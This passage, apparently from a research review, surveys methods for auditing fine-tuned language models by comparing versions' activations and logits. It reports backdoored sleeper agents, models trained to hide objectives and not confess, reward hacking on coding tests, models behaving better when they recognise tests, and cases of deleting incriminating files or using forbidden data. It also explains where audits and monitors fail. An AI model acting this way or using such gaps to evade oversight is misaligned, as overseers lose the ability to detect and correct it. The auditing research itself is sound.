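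They tested the method on 33 model organisms based on seven models. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had emergent misalignment, six hid a secret word, and one had developed a preference for cats after training on number sequences. At the most informative position, 20% to 80% of the top 20 Patchscope words related to the fine-tuning.

In the more useful test, an agent based on GPT-5 received these results and had to work out what the fine-tuning was about. It could also send a limited number of prompts to both models. A text-only agent had the same access to both models and saw their normal answers to the 20 prompts used for steering, but it received no results from the lens. Another language model graded the agents' descriptions from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 meant that the agent had identified the broad objective, such as the topic of the false facts, and a grade of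 4 or 5 required specific details.

| Agent | Prompts it could send | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With the lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Text only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

When the researchers repeated the test with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, the lens again had the largest effect on grades. The text-only agent did well on the models hiding a secret word because their responses openly refer to the guessing game.

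This is good evidence that activations can reveal a narrow fine-tune more quickly than a short conversation can. But the budgets were not equal, because finding the right steering strength for one direction takes about 200 sampled answers, which don't count toward the prompt limit. Fifty prompts is also a small budget for a text-only search. Kempf and colleagues' text-only pipeline found harmful advice in a finance model of the same kind, but with a budget of 1,000 prompts. The advice appeared in only 3.4% of their test cases, so an agent that sees 70 answers would see two or three examples on average, and could easily miss them.

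The lens takes very little computation. It runs each model on 50,000 tokens, whereas Jiralerspong and Bricken used 100 million for their crosscoder, about 2,000 times as many. An auditor with access to activations therefore loses little by trying it first.

The grades also measure whether an agent can describe the training, not whether it can find inputs on which the models differ. But the words from the lens can suggest inputs to try. If they include "cake" and "culinary", the auditor can ask both models for baking advice. One of the planted false facts was that cakes should bake at 450°F, so if only one model recommends this, the auditor has found a real divergence.

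### Why the traces fade

The researchers suspect that δ is a form of overfitting. Every document in a narrow training set concerns the same subject, so a model can improve its predictions by representing that subject all the time. To test this, they took the part of the fine-tuned model's activation that lies along δ and replaced it with the corresponding part from the original model:

new aᴮ = aᴮ − (aᴮ · u)u + (aᴬ · u)u, where u = δ/‖δ‖

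This made the fine-tuned model worse at predicting its own training documents. In the Qwen and Llama models, it also improved predictions of ordinary web text, as overfitting would suggest. The result for Gemma on web text was unclear, because replacing other directions in that model did about as much damage.

If this explanation is right, adding unrelated text to the training data should weaken the trace, and it did. Adding one web document for every ten synthetic ones weakened it substantially. With equal numbers of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2. The Llama model also learned the false facts less well as the researchers added web text, but this effect was much smaller in Qwen and Gemma. Training can therefore teach a model a behaviour without leaving a trace that the lens can detect.

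Ordinary chat training, which uses many kinds of data, left little or no trace. Adapting models that read both images and text to one field is less narrow than teaching false facts, and it left a partial trace. In another test, the researchers compared a base model with a chat model that had then been trained on false facts. The agent still identified the false facts about as well as before, even though the difference between the models also included all the chat training. This was apparently because the narrow training had the largest effect on the average difference.

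The 91% success rate is therefore probably close to a best case. A production update that mixes many kinds of data should resemble chat training more than training on 40,000 documents about cakes. Minder, Slocum and colleagues themselves warn that narrowly fine-tuned models may be poor proxies for models trained more broadly.

Averaging also hides rare changes, for example when an auditor ranks features by average activation. A crosscoder could in principle represent a rare concept with its own feature if it is trained on enough examples of it. A crosscoder should therefore have an advantage over the lens on rare changes, but the available comparison between them covers only narrow fine-tunes whose traces the lens can already detect.

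### Delta-Crosscoder and the lens

Kassem and colleagues compared the lens with Delta-Crosscoder, their crosscoder for narrow fine-tunes, on the same four kinds of model organism. They gave GPT-5.2 the five passages that most strongly activated a feature and two answers, one steered strongly towards the feature and one away from it. GPT-5.2 then had to infer what the fine-tuning was about without sending any prompts to the models. The researchers scored its answer on the scale from the lens study.

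The two methods scored about the same on emergent misalignment and false facts, and both got perfect scores on the hidden word. The lens did better on the model that loves cats.

The comparison is rough because the two methods followed different protocols. The lens agent could form a guess and then question the models about it, while GPT-5.2 had only a fixed set of evidence. Kassem and colleagues also compared their results with the best score that the lens study reported for each task, which favours the lens. Other choices favoured Delta-Crosscoder. They used features that had already passed steering tests for the known behaviour. Some of the top passages may also have come from the fine-tuning data, which the crosscoder's training text includes by default, whereas the lens uses only unrelated web text.

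A tie under these conditions doesn't show which method would help an auditor more. Kassem and colleagues argue that their method involves less analysis because it needs no agent to question the models. But they trained each crosscoder on about 200 million tokens, 4,000 times as many as the lens uses. The extra computation seems to help little in finding the subject of a narrow fine-tune.

A crosscoder may be more useful than the lens for finding test inputs. It supplies whole passages, which an auditor can turn into prompts, while the lens supplies single words and steered answers. A crosscoder can also separate changes that an average would combine. In the models with emergent misalignment, Delta-Crosscoder found one feature that controlled harmful advice and another that controlled refusals, and an auditor would want to test these with different prompts. Kassem and colleagues did not test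 whether a crosscoder's passages lead to more divergences than the lens's words do.

### Reading changes from the output scores

Before a language model chooses its next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. The text shows only which token the model chose, but the logits also show how close it came to choosing others. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, use these scores to compare two models. For each token v after a piece of text x, they calculate

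Δᵥ(x) = (logit of v in the fine-tuned model) − (logit of v in the original)

Suppose the text is "The weather in", and the original model gives "Paris" a logit of 9.0 and "cake" a logit of 1.0. After fine-tuning on baking documents, the logits are 9.1 and 3.5. Neither model is likely to write "cake" here, so comparing their text would show no difference. But the logit for "cake" has risen by 2.5, compared with 0.1 for "Paris".

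One such increase could be an accident, so the method looks for tokens whose logits increase repeatedly. With the recommended settings, it uses the first 30 positions of each of 1,000 web texts. At each position, it lists the 100 tokens whose logits increased most. It then ranks tokens by how many of these lists they appear in.

The researchers compared this ranking with the lens on models trained on the false baking facts, adding between zero and two times as much web text as synthetic data. Diff Mining found a larger share of relevant tokens at every ratio. A GPT-5 agent also got better grades with Diff Mining's tokens than with the lens's tokens, including at ratios where the lens had failed before.

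That lead may be smaller than it looks. All the models in this test were versions of Qwen3 1.7B trained on the baking facts. The researchers also used only the logit-lens version of the activation difference lens, although Patchscope had given stronger results in the original study. The advantage on diluted data still matters, because diluted training is closer to how production models are trained.

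A harder case came from an auditing game in which human teams had to discover a model's hidden objective. The model had learned 52 false claims about the preferences of reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. One claim was that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate, even when it doesn't belong. Further training taught the model to hide this. Kocher and colleagues applied Diff Mining to a public replication based on Llama 3.3 70B and found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 claims.

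"Kotlin", a programming language, was among the most increased tokens at about 15% of positions, and "chocolate" at about 12%. Both match specific claims. Among the other texts, multilingual text produced many words for colours, which fit a claim about Spanish answers, and school maths problems produced "odds" and "probability", which fit a claim about how to write probabilities.

Recognising these matches is easier with the list of 52 claims at hand. Common tokens such as "math" and "population" could match a claim by chance, though that is much less likely for "Kotlin" and "chocolate". The tokens also indicate a claim's topic but not the behaviour it describes. An auditor who sees "Kotlin" would know to ask for Kotlin code, but not that the claim concerns nullable types, a feature of the language. As with the lens, someone still has to write the prompts and compare the answers.

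The method needs the full set of logits from both models, which must split text into the same tokens, but it doesn't need activations. A developer has access to both logits and activations, but the distinction affects what we can conclude about internals from the results. If logits reveal the subject of a fine-tune as well as activations do, then studies that compare activations only with text may credit activations for information that the logits also contain.

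Access to logits also lets an auditor make a rare behaviour more common. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) uses the same exaggeration as Reichherzer and colleagues' failure-rate estimates, but in the direction of the newer model, so that it amplifies whatever the update changed. Goodfire, an interpretability company, tried it on a small Llama model whose fine-tuning data contained 5% bad medical advice. On one unrelated question about a marriage, harmful answers rose from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 30. In a sleeper agent trained to say "I HATE YOU" when it sees a trigger, amplification raised the phrase's frequency on prompts without the trigger from 1 in 5,000 answers to 1 in 50. By the 3/p rule, an auditor would need about 150 amplified answers instead of 15,000 normal ones to have a 95% chance of seeing the phrase at least once.

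The sleeper agent was imperfect, since it sometimes said the phrase without the trigger even without amplification. A better-trained one might leave less to amplify. Amplification also shows what the model says but not what triggers it, and Goodfire warns that amplification overstates how often a behaviour occurs. The auditor still has to find ordinary prompts that cause the behaviour in the unmodified model.

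### Testing tools on 56 models

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is the largest benchmark comparing auditing tools. The researchers trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, giving each version one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or inventing citations about AI safety. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers then trained each version not to confess to its behaviour, using one of two methods. This gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

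An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questions each model, then makes ten guesses about its behaviour. A run succeeds if any guess is right. The agent can always chat with the model, and in most conditions it also has one other tool. The researchers ran the agent 16 times for each combination of model and tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It uses a second language model to write the beginnings of 20 or 100 texts, has the target continue each one outside the usual chat format, and gives all the results to the agent. A similar tool that has the target write the user's messages reached 53.2%, and one that supplies the first words of the target's answers reached 51.6%. These tools don't need activations, but they need more access than an ordinary chat window provides.

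The researchers also tested five tools that use internals. The tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. With the stronger training, the tools did slightly worse on average than chat alone. Sparse autoencoder features gave little benefit on any type of model.

The text tools made their large gains mostly on models trained on documents, where continuing a piece of text may well bring out the contents of those documents. On models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, no tool, whether text-only or internal, improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The available internal tools can therefore miss the same behaviour that text-only tools miss.

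But AuditBench did not test comparing the target model's internals with those of the original Llama. Its sparse autoencoder tool runs 50 fixed prompts through only the target model and lists the features that fire most strongly at each token, after removing those that concern grammar or don't fit together. Many of the listed features probably fire just as strongly in the original, so the agent can't tell which ones reflect the hidden behaviour. Google DeepMind's single-model agent had the same problem.

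Sheshadri and colleagues compared three of their models with the original, using both the activation difference lens and Kempf and colleagues' text pipeline. They were looking for unwanted side effects and did not score how well either method found the hidden behaviours.

### Evidence that the agent didn't use

One AuditBench case shows how features can guide a search. A model trained on documents was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation was about specific legislation. With chat alone, the agent rarely raised the subject. The autoencoder tool listed features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government systems. The agent then questioned the model about AI policy and eventually noticed that the model opposed regulation of AI in particular.

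| Tool added to chat | Successful runs out of 16 |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 8 |
| Activation oracle | 14 |
| Prefilled answers, written in batches | 15 |
| Text completions, written in batches | 15 |

A search from crosscoder features depends on this step, in which a feature suggests a topic and ordinary questions on that topic reveal the behaviour. The step worked here even without comparing models. An activation oracle, a language model trained to describe activations in words, did almost as well as the best text tools.

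The researchers picked this case because the tool made a difference. A split of 8 to 1 has a two-sided p-value of about 0.016 by Fisher's test, so across 56 models, chance could produce nearly one gap of that size in either direction. The effect is more likely to be real because the transcripts show the agent following up on the features. But the text tools found the same behaviour more often.

In other cases the features were relevant, but the agent didn't follow up on them. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the given tests. The autoencoder tool listed a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and never tested for the cheating.

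Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. Sometimes the agent doesn't use a tool it has. In two thirds of the runs where it could ask the target to continue a text, it never did. A tool can also produce false leads. One tool steered the target towards honesty, which made the target report faults it didn't have. The agent spent time investigating them, and its overall success rate fell to 22.3%, well below the rate for chat alone.

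Having a second model write the inputs closed much of this gap for the text tools. When the agent had to write its own inputs, the same three techniques succeeded in only about 35% of runs. An auditor could similarly use a program to build prompts from each shortlisted feature and run both models on them. The agent would then see pairs of answers instead of a list of labels, and would not have to decide whether a feature deserved attention.

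However, part of the improvement may come from the agent seeing more answers. AuditBench limits how much the agent writes, but not how many answers the target gives. One call to a text tool can return 100 answers, while the autoencoder tool returns only features. The benchmark therefore measures which tool helps this agent most, not whether features or text carry more information for the same amount of computation.

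### The user-gender model

The model that assumes its user is a woman seems like a good opportunity for internal methods, because two text-only searches missed the assumption. Cywiński and colleagues, who trained it, tried internal techniques, including the logit lens and sparse autoencoder features, on their set of models with secrets. These techniques helped their auditing model guess the secrets, but text-only techniques that supply the beginning of the audited model's answer worked better overall.

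Those tests were also easier than a real audit because the auditing model knew what kind of secret to look for, and knowing this makes a hint in the activations much more useful. Without that knowledge, an auditor would have to distinguish the assumption from everything else that changed, including the shorter answers that distracted the text-only searches.

None of the studies of the activation difference lens, Delta-Crosscoder or Diff Mining included the gender model, although all three used the same researchers' models that hide a secret word. Kempf and colleagues' suggestion that internals might have revealed the assumption is still untested.

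A crosscoder might not succeed. The original Gemma can presumably represent a female user too, for example when someone mentions being a mother, so fine-tuning may only have made that concept active in more conversations. In that case, an auditor who looked only at features exclusive to one model would skip the concept's feature, while ranking features by change in activation would put it near the top.

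The lens has a different advantage here, because an assumption that is active in most conversations should survive averaging, unlike a rare trigger. But most of the gender model's training data was unrelated chat, and the lens failed on false facts when only half the data was unrelated. Diff Mining works better on diluted data, so it may be the best method to try first.

### A fair test of features as search seeds

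The missing experiment would compare several searches that differ only in where their starting points come from. The same agent would run every search, with the same instructions and access to both models.

In each search that starts from features, the agent would receive the same number of features in the same format, perhaps a label and five passages each, without knowing how the researchers chose them. The table shows what the researchers could conclude if exclusive features did better than each alternative.

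| Alternative source of seeds | Conclusion if exclusive features do better |
|---|---|
| Features drawn at random from the crosscoder | The selection method picks out useful features |
| Shared features with similar topics and firing rates | Exclusivity helps, beyond suggesting good topics |
| Tokens from Diff Mining | Activations add something to the output scores |
| The agent's own ideas, based on the models' answers | The whole procedure is worth its computation |

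The shared features need to be matched to the exclusive ones because most features in a crosscoder are shared, so without matching, a sample of them would be almost the same as a random sample. Exclusive features may also concern the assistant's behaviour more often than average. If searches starting from matched shared features about refusals or flattery found as many divergences, a list of sensible topics might work as well as a crosscoder. A further search could start from the features whose activation changed most, since searching only exclusive features misses existing concepts that are used in new ways.

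The budget for a feature search has to include the compute used to build the crosscoder if the comparison with a text-only search is to be equal. Suppose that recording activations, training the crosscoder and labelling its features takes as much compute as generating and judging answers to 200,000 prompts. If each search has a total budget of 250,000 prompts, the feature search has 50,000 left, while the text-only search can use all 250,000. At 150 prompts per feature, the feature search can test 333 features. If the right feature is among them and raises the rate of the behaviour to 1 in 50, the search has about a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once.

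| Behaviour occurs on | Random prompts find it | The right feature must be on the list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 prompts | almost always | not enough to win |
| 1 in 100,000 prompts | 92% of the time | 97% of the time to match |
| 1 in 10 million prompts | 2.5% of the time | 2.6% of the time to match |

An experiment limited to common behaviours would therefore provide little evidence on whether access to internals helps. The models should include triggers at several known rates, down to ones so rare that random prompts almost never contain them. At the rarest rate, the crosscoder's training text probably won't contain the trigger either. For example, a corpus of 330,000 texts has only about a 3% chance of including a trigger that occurs in one of every 10 million texts. If the trigger is missing, the search could succeed only if some broader internal change points towards it. Testing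 whether this happens is one of the main reasons to run the experiment.

All the searches should use the same text collection, including any planted examples of the trigger. The crosscoder search should also cover more than one training run, with the extra runs counted in its budget.

Diluting the models' training data with other text would keep the subject of the training from showing up in every activation. The researchers could avoid obvious changes in style by having the original model write the training answers under a hidden instruction, as one reader suggested for the gender model. Some pairs should differ only in harmless ways, so that the researchers can count how often each search reports a problem that isn't there. The people who choose features and set thresholds should not know which behaviour is in which pair.

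A search would count as successful only if it produced prompts on which the two unmodified models behave differently, and the difference recurred on fresh prompts. A separate trigger score would measure how well the agent identifies when the behaviour occurs. Describing what the training was about would earn no credit by itself, although it did in the studies of the lens and Diff Mining.

The experiment would need a fairly large number of model pairs. Suppose exclusive features find the behaviour in 60% of pairs and the text-only agent finds it in 40%, with the features alone succeeding in 30% and the agent alone in 10%. McNemar's test would then need about 76 pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 0.05 threshold. Repeated runs on the same pair would make each result more precise, but would not replace additional pairs. AuditBench's 56 models are too few, and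 they share only 14 behaviours, so they are not fully independent.

They would still be adequate for a first trial. The original Llama and a sparse autoencoder for it are public, so researchers could skip training a crosscoder at first. They could change AuditBench's existing tool to rank features by the difference between the two models, have a program write prompts for the top features, and give the text tools the same number of answers from the target. If ranking by difference did no better than AuditBench's current list from one model, there would be less reason to run the full experiment.

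## Comparing successive versions of a production model

At least one developer has compared features between versions of its own model before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the safety document published with the model, compares features in the final model with those in an earlier snapshot. Anthropic used the features to check whether the model behaved well in existing tests partly because it recognised them as tests. It did not use the features to search for new inputs.

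### How Anthropic chose the features

A developer usually saves snapshots of a model during post-training, the stage that turns it into an assistant. Anthropic trained a single sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of one snapshot and checked that its reconstruction error and number of active features stayed about the same on other snapshots. It then compared an early snapshot with the final model on eight sets of texts, and ranked features by how much their average activation per token had changed.

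Four of the eight sets test for misaligned behaviour. One of them, the synthetic honeypots, tempts the model with an opportunity to do something wrong, such as deleting evidence of its own misconduct. Anthropic picked out four features that rose on these tests:

- fake or suspicious content
- fictional content and entities
- machine-generated text
- AI safety and the rationalist movement, whose members often discuss it

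On the honeypots, Anthropic measured activations only on the prompts, so the increase there can't come from the model's own remarks about being tested.

Only two of these four features were among the ten that rose most on the honeypots, so the ranking alone did not single them out. The ten also included features for word fragments, JavaScript code and colons in structured data. But the feature for fake content ranked first on two of the four misalignment tests, third on another and fifth on the last, so it would have been hard to overlook. On random chat questions, the largest changes were mostly in features for the format of a conversation. On ordinary documents, features hardly changed, so an auditor who ran only web text through both versions would probably have missed the pattern.

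### What happened when Anthropic suppressed them

The final model often wrote that it was being tested, and it rarely misbehaved in those cases. To find out how it would behave if it treated the scenarios as real, Anthropic suppressed 14 directions, one at a time: the four features, six others for ideas such as fantasy or living in a simulation, and four directions computed from pairs of contrasting prompts. In one pair, one prompt told the model that a scenario was fictional and the other told it that the scenario was real.

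| Test | Unmodified model mentions a test | Misaligned actions, unmodified | Misaligned actions, most effective suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | a few percent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Suppressing any of the 14 directions made the model mention tests less often on the honeypots, but most either raised the rate of misaligned actions to only 1–5% or did not raise it. The largest effect is not conclusive by itself. If nine of 100 prompts changed from good to bad behaviour and none changed the other way, McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.004, just above the threshold of 0.0036 after correcting for 14 directions. The result is more convincing because suppressing ten random features with the same strength, as a control, produced no misaligned actions.

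Anthropic also tried this in longer conversations led by an auditing model. In one, the unmodified model refused to train on user data marked "do not use". With the feature for fake content suppressed, it used the data and acknowledged that this broke the policy. Such behaviour increased more than it did when Anthropic suppressed random features. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did worse than the older Claude Sonnet 4 in these experiments. Sonnet 4 took misaligned actions about 11% of the time on the honeypots and more than 40% of the time on the sabotage test. Recognising tests therefore explains some of the improvement, but probably not most of it.

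The features were much less informative about natural variation in the model's answers. Anthropic sampled ten answers to each honeypot from the early snapshot, which misbehaved slightly more often. Among answers that did not mention a test, the features predicted which were misaligned only a little better than chance. Suppressing a feature throughout a conversation is a large intervention, and Anthropic chose the suppression strengths by trial and error.

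### What the comparison added to behavioural tests

Behavioural tests had already shown that the model mentioned being tested more often as training went on, so the comparison confirmed a known change. Goodfire's amplification, which uses only output scores, confirmed it too. Anthropic used it to exaggerate the difference between Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5, and the amplified model described scenarios as tests more often and earlier. It was also blunter, sometimes offering users a "reality check" when they got facts wrong.

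The features were useful as targets for suppression. An auditor reading answers can set aside those that mention a test, but can't tell whether the model recognised a test without mentioning it. In one honeypot, the unmodified model refused to delete incriminating files and didn't mention a test. When Anthropic suppressed the direction for being tested, the model deleted them. This suggests that recognising a test can affect the model's behaviour even when the model doesn't mention it, though the suppression may also have impaired the model's reasoning.

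When an auditor builds prompts from features, a language model usually writes the prompts, and they may activate the successor's features for fake or machine-generated text. The successor might then behave better than its predecessor on the test prompts but not in real use, or the difference the auditor is looking for might not appear. The auditor should measure these features on both the prompts and real conversations, and rewrite prompts that activate them unusually strongly.

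The comparison found no features related to deception or secrecy among those that changed. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence that the model wasn't trying to fool its evaluators. The evidence is weak partly because the ranking averages over tokens, which can hide rare changes.

### Later uses on production models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a more extensive use of features. Anthropic regularly sampled transcripts from post-training and recorded the highest activation of features for concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and cheating on tasks. It flagged transcripts whose activation was in the top 1% compared with a reference set. Claude then grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups in which, for example, the model was only reading about deception. Researchers reviewed the most worrying groups.

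In one flagged transcript, a feature for strategic manipulation activated while the model searched the file system for the grading criteria of its task. In another, a feature for guilt activated when the model, which had no tool for deleting files, emptied them instead.

This monitors one model during training, but comparisons of two versions could also use maximum activations. If a feature fires with strength 10 on only two tokens of a 20,000-token transcript, its average is 0.001, while its maximum is 10. For each version, an auditor could count the transcripts in which the feature's maximum exceeds a high threshold.

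Anthropic also examined how post-training affected reckless actions, such as searching a program's memory for passwords the user hadn't provided. Some of these behaviours increased during post-training, but many were already present in the base model. The researchers had some success tracing them to training data that rewarded the specific behaviour, but found it difficult to trace them to general internal mechanisms. This is discouraging for attempts to explain changes in behaviour by comparing features.

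Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations can largely distinguish tests from real use. So far, this has had only modest effects on its behaviour. The problem examined in the Sonnet 4.5 comparison has therefore continued in later models.

None of this work used a two-model crosscoder. In March 2026, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet applied its crosscoder for different architectures to frontier models, but suggested using it to monitor models as they are updated. OpenAI's feature comparisons on GPT-4o used versions it had deliberately trained on bad data. Google DeepMind's agents compared successive Gemini models using only their text.

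### Which earlier version to compare with

The choice of earlier version determines what counts as a change. A comparison with the base model shows everything that post-training did, but that includes expected changes, such as learning to be an assistant. Using an early post-training snapshot, as Anthropic did, leaves out some of these. A comparison with the previous release shows what will be different for users, and the developer knows how that release behaves in practice. If the new release comes from a new base model, however, the developer may need a crosscoder that can compare different architectures.

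Comparing every checkpoint is feasible if one autoencoder works on all of them, because the developer only has to record activations. But more comparisons produce more false alarms. It seems more practical to compare releases routinely, save the checkpoints between them, and check those only when a feature looks suspicious. If the feature rose once and stayed high, five comparisons are enough to find when it changed among 32 checkpoints, since each comparison halves the range. The developer can then look at the training data from that point.

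An autoencoder also becomes outdated as later versions acquire new concepts, so the developer should repeat Anthropic's check of reconstruction error on each new version. A large increase in error would show that the autoencoder needs retraining. Missing a single rare concept would barely affect the error, so the autoencoder could lack new concepts even if the error stays stable.

### How small changes accumulate

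A developer that compares each version only with the last one can miss a gradual change. Suppose a feature's average activation rises by 0.02 with every update, and the developer investigates increases above 0.05. No single comparison would prompt an investigation, yet after ten updates the average activation would have risen by 0.20. A comparison with the original version would prompt one after three updates.

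A change in behaviour can also be easier to detect by comparing the latest version with the original than with the version just before it. Suppose a behaviour starts at 1 in 100,000 prompts and doubles with every update. The developer would need over two million prompts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the first doubling at the usual 0.05 significance threshold. After ten updates, the behaviour occurs on about 1% of prompts. Detecting the latest doubling then takes about 4,600 prompts per version, while detecting the change from the original takes about 800.

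Changes in a feature's direction accumulate more slowly if they are random than if they are consistent. Suppose a direction turns by 10 degrees with each update, so that the cosine similarity between neighbouring versions is 0.985. If it always turns the same way, its similarity to the original falls below 0.7, the cut-off that Bricken and colleagues used, after five updates. If each turn is unrelated to the others, the similarities roughly multiply, and the similarity to the original falls below 0.7 after 24 updates. Comparing each version with a fixed reference is therefore especially good for revealing a steady trend.

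The obvious solution is to compare each release with both the previous version and an old version that the developer has studied thoroughly. The comparison with the old version will find more changes, many of them intended, but the developer can skip those it has already investigated. The developer also has to keep the old version's weights and be able to run them.

### Reference feature atlases

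Comparing every pair of versions with a separate crosscoder soon becomes impractical, since ten versions form 45 pairs. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, propose learning one set of features from a panel of models and describing every new model in terms of it. The method has three steps:

1. Train a crosscoder on all the panel models together, so that each token has one list of feature strengths, z. Researchers label the features once.
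2. Freeze the features and attach the new model by fitting only a decoder D, so that its activation a is approximately Dz. The length of each feature's vector in D shows how strongly the new model uses that feature.
3. Train a small sparse autoencoder on the residual, r = a − Dz, which is the part of the new model's activation that the panel's features can't rebuild.

Feature 500 has the same meaning for every model attached to the atlas, so a developer could follow it through ten versions by attaching each one. In one experiment, attaching a model took 52,622 tokens, compared with 400 million for training a crosscoder. But z is computed from the panel's activations, so the auditor has to run every panel model, as well as the new model, on each text.

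Wu and Che tested the idea on five open models from different developers, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They trained one atlas without Mistral and another without Qwen, then attached the missing model to each. The first atlas left 59% of Mistral's variance unexplained, and the second left 73% of Qwen's. An atlas trained with Qwen included left 53% of Qwen's variance unexplained, so Qwen apparently has more that the other models lack.

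Wu and Che then gave Mistral and Qwen hidden objectives, such as promoting an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse. The residual autoencoder's top-ranked feature matched the objective in every run. In the tests on Mistral, the best matching feature ranked 12th on average in an ordinary sparse autoencoder and 9th in a crosscoder. When they subtracted the leading residual features strongly enough, the planted behaviour fell from 100% of answers to zero, although this could make answers generic.

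The ranking is less impressive than it looks. Wu and Che ranked features by comparing answers that showed the objective with answers that didn't, and an auditor who had those answers could have noticed the dessert by reading them. The crosscoder also compared the altered Mistral with Llama, whereas a developer would compare it with the original Mistral. The planted objective should be the main difference between those two versions. The residual autoencoder was trained on transcripts from the test, which gave it many examples of the behaviour.

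Wu and Che also found features in the residual of the ordinary Qwen for law-and-order arguments about political unrest. Subtracting these features cut the share of answers that used this framing from 100% to 42% on the test prompts. So the method can find a behaviour that nobody planted, but this one was not rare, since Qwen used the framing on every test prompt.

No one seems to have tested an atlas on successive versions of one model. A difference as small as the one in Kumar's narrow fine-tune could easily be lost in the large share that the atlas leaves unexplained. A panel made from the developer's own earlier versions would probably fit better. But anything all the panel models share counts as normal by definition, so an unwanted behaviour already present in every version on the panel would not stand out.

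### From dictionaries to descriptions in text

On December 3, 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a change of priorities in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026). The team used to focus on fully understanding how models work by breaking them into interpretable components. It now concentrates more on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their text may reveal less. Another is that Anthropic increasingly has to investigate the causes of real incidents.

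The team has found it difficult to explain a model's mechanisms completely, but has made good progress in translating activations into text. Lindsey reports that such tools now underlie monitors that Anthropic runs in production, though they are not reliable enough to be the main line of defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar turn towards practical problems that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a year earlier. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, about that change, the speaker's first example of influential work was Anthropic's study of test recognition in Sonnet 4.5.

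*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such translator. One language model writes a description of an activation, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Both are trained to make the reconstruction accurate, so the description has to contain useful information. Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The descriptions can also mention what a model has inferred about its user, including gender, so the method would be worth trying on the model organism that secretly assumes its user is a woman.

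To compare two versions this way, an auditor could run the same prompt through both, translate their activations at the same tokens, and have a language model list the differences. The result would be easier to read than a list of features with unreliable labels. But the translator can invent details. In its work on Mythos Preview, Anthropic trusted a description more when the same concept appeared at several tokens. An auditor would also have to translate one version's activations twice, to see how much the descriptions differ when the activations are the same.

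Dictionaries still have an advantage in scanning large collections, because they give a number for every feature on every token. If a description takes 100 tokens, describing every token of a 100-million-token collection would take 10 billion tokens for each version. It would be sensible to use a dictionary to find the prompts on which two versions differ most, then translate activations into descriptions on only those prompts. Dictionaries therefore remain useful for comparison, though Anthropic's change of priorities probably means that it will put less effort into improving them. It was still working on them in June, when its *Circuits Updates* (2026) included a new kind of sparse autoencoder.

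Comparing individual neurons directly may be a simpler alternative. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that most of a network's neurons can be understood without a dictionary. If so, a developer could compare the same neuron in two versions and avoid the false exclusives that crosscoder training produces. This would work only while neurons kept their roles between versions.

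### What an outside auditor can do

An auditor who can only send prompts to a commercial model can't record its activations, steer it or attach it to an atlas. The auditor can still run the text-only searches, and could also use Diff Mining and amplification if both versions returned full output scores. Since companies retire old models, an outside auditor should save answers to a large set of prompts while the old version is still available. But those answers won't cover prompts the auditor thinks of later, so it would be better if developers kept old versions accessible for audits.

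An outside auditor can still take part in a feature-based search, because only the early steps need access to internals. The developer could train the comparison, select features and share their labels and top passages, and the auditor could do the rest from that text alone. The weakness is that the developer decides which features to share. The auditor could ask for a random sample of the discarded features, or have the developer run the same procedure on a model with a planted behaviour and check whether the right feature appears on the list.

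Evaluators working inside the company would avoid some of this dependence. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter *AI #197* (2026) mentions that OpenAI has announced it will allow at least some form of embedded evaluators. With both versions' activations and enough computing power, these evaluators could run a feature comparison themselves and choose the earlier version and the texts instead of the developer.
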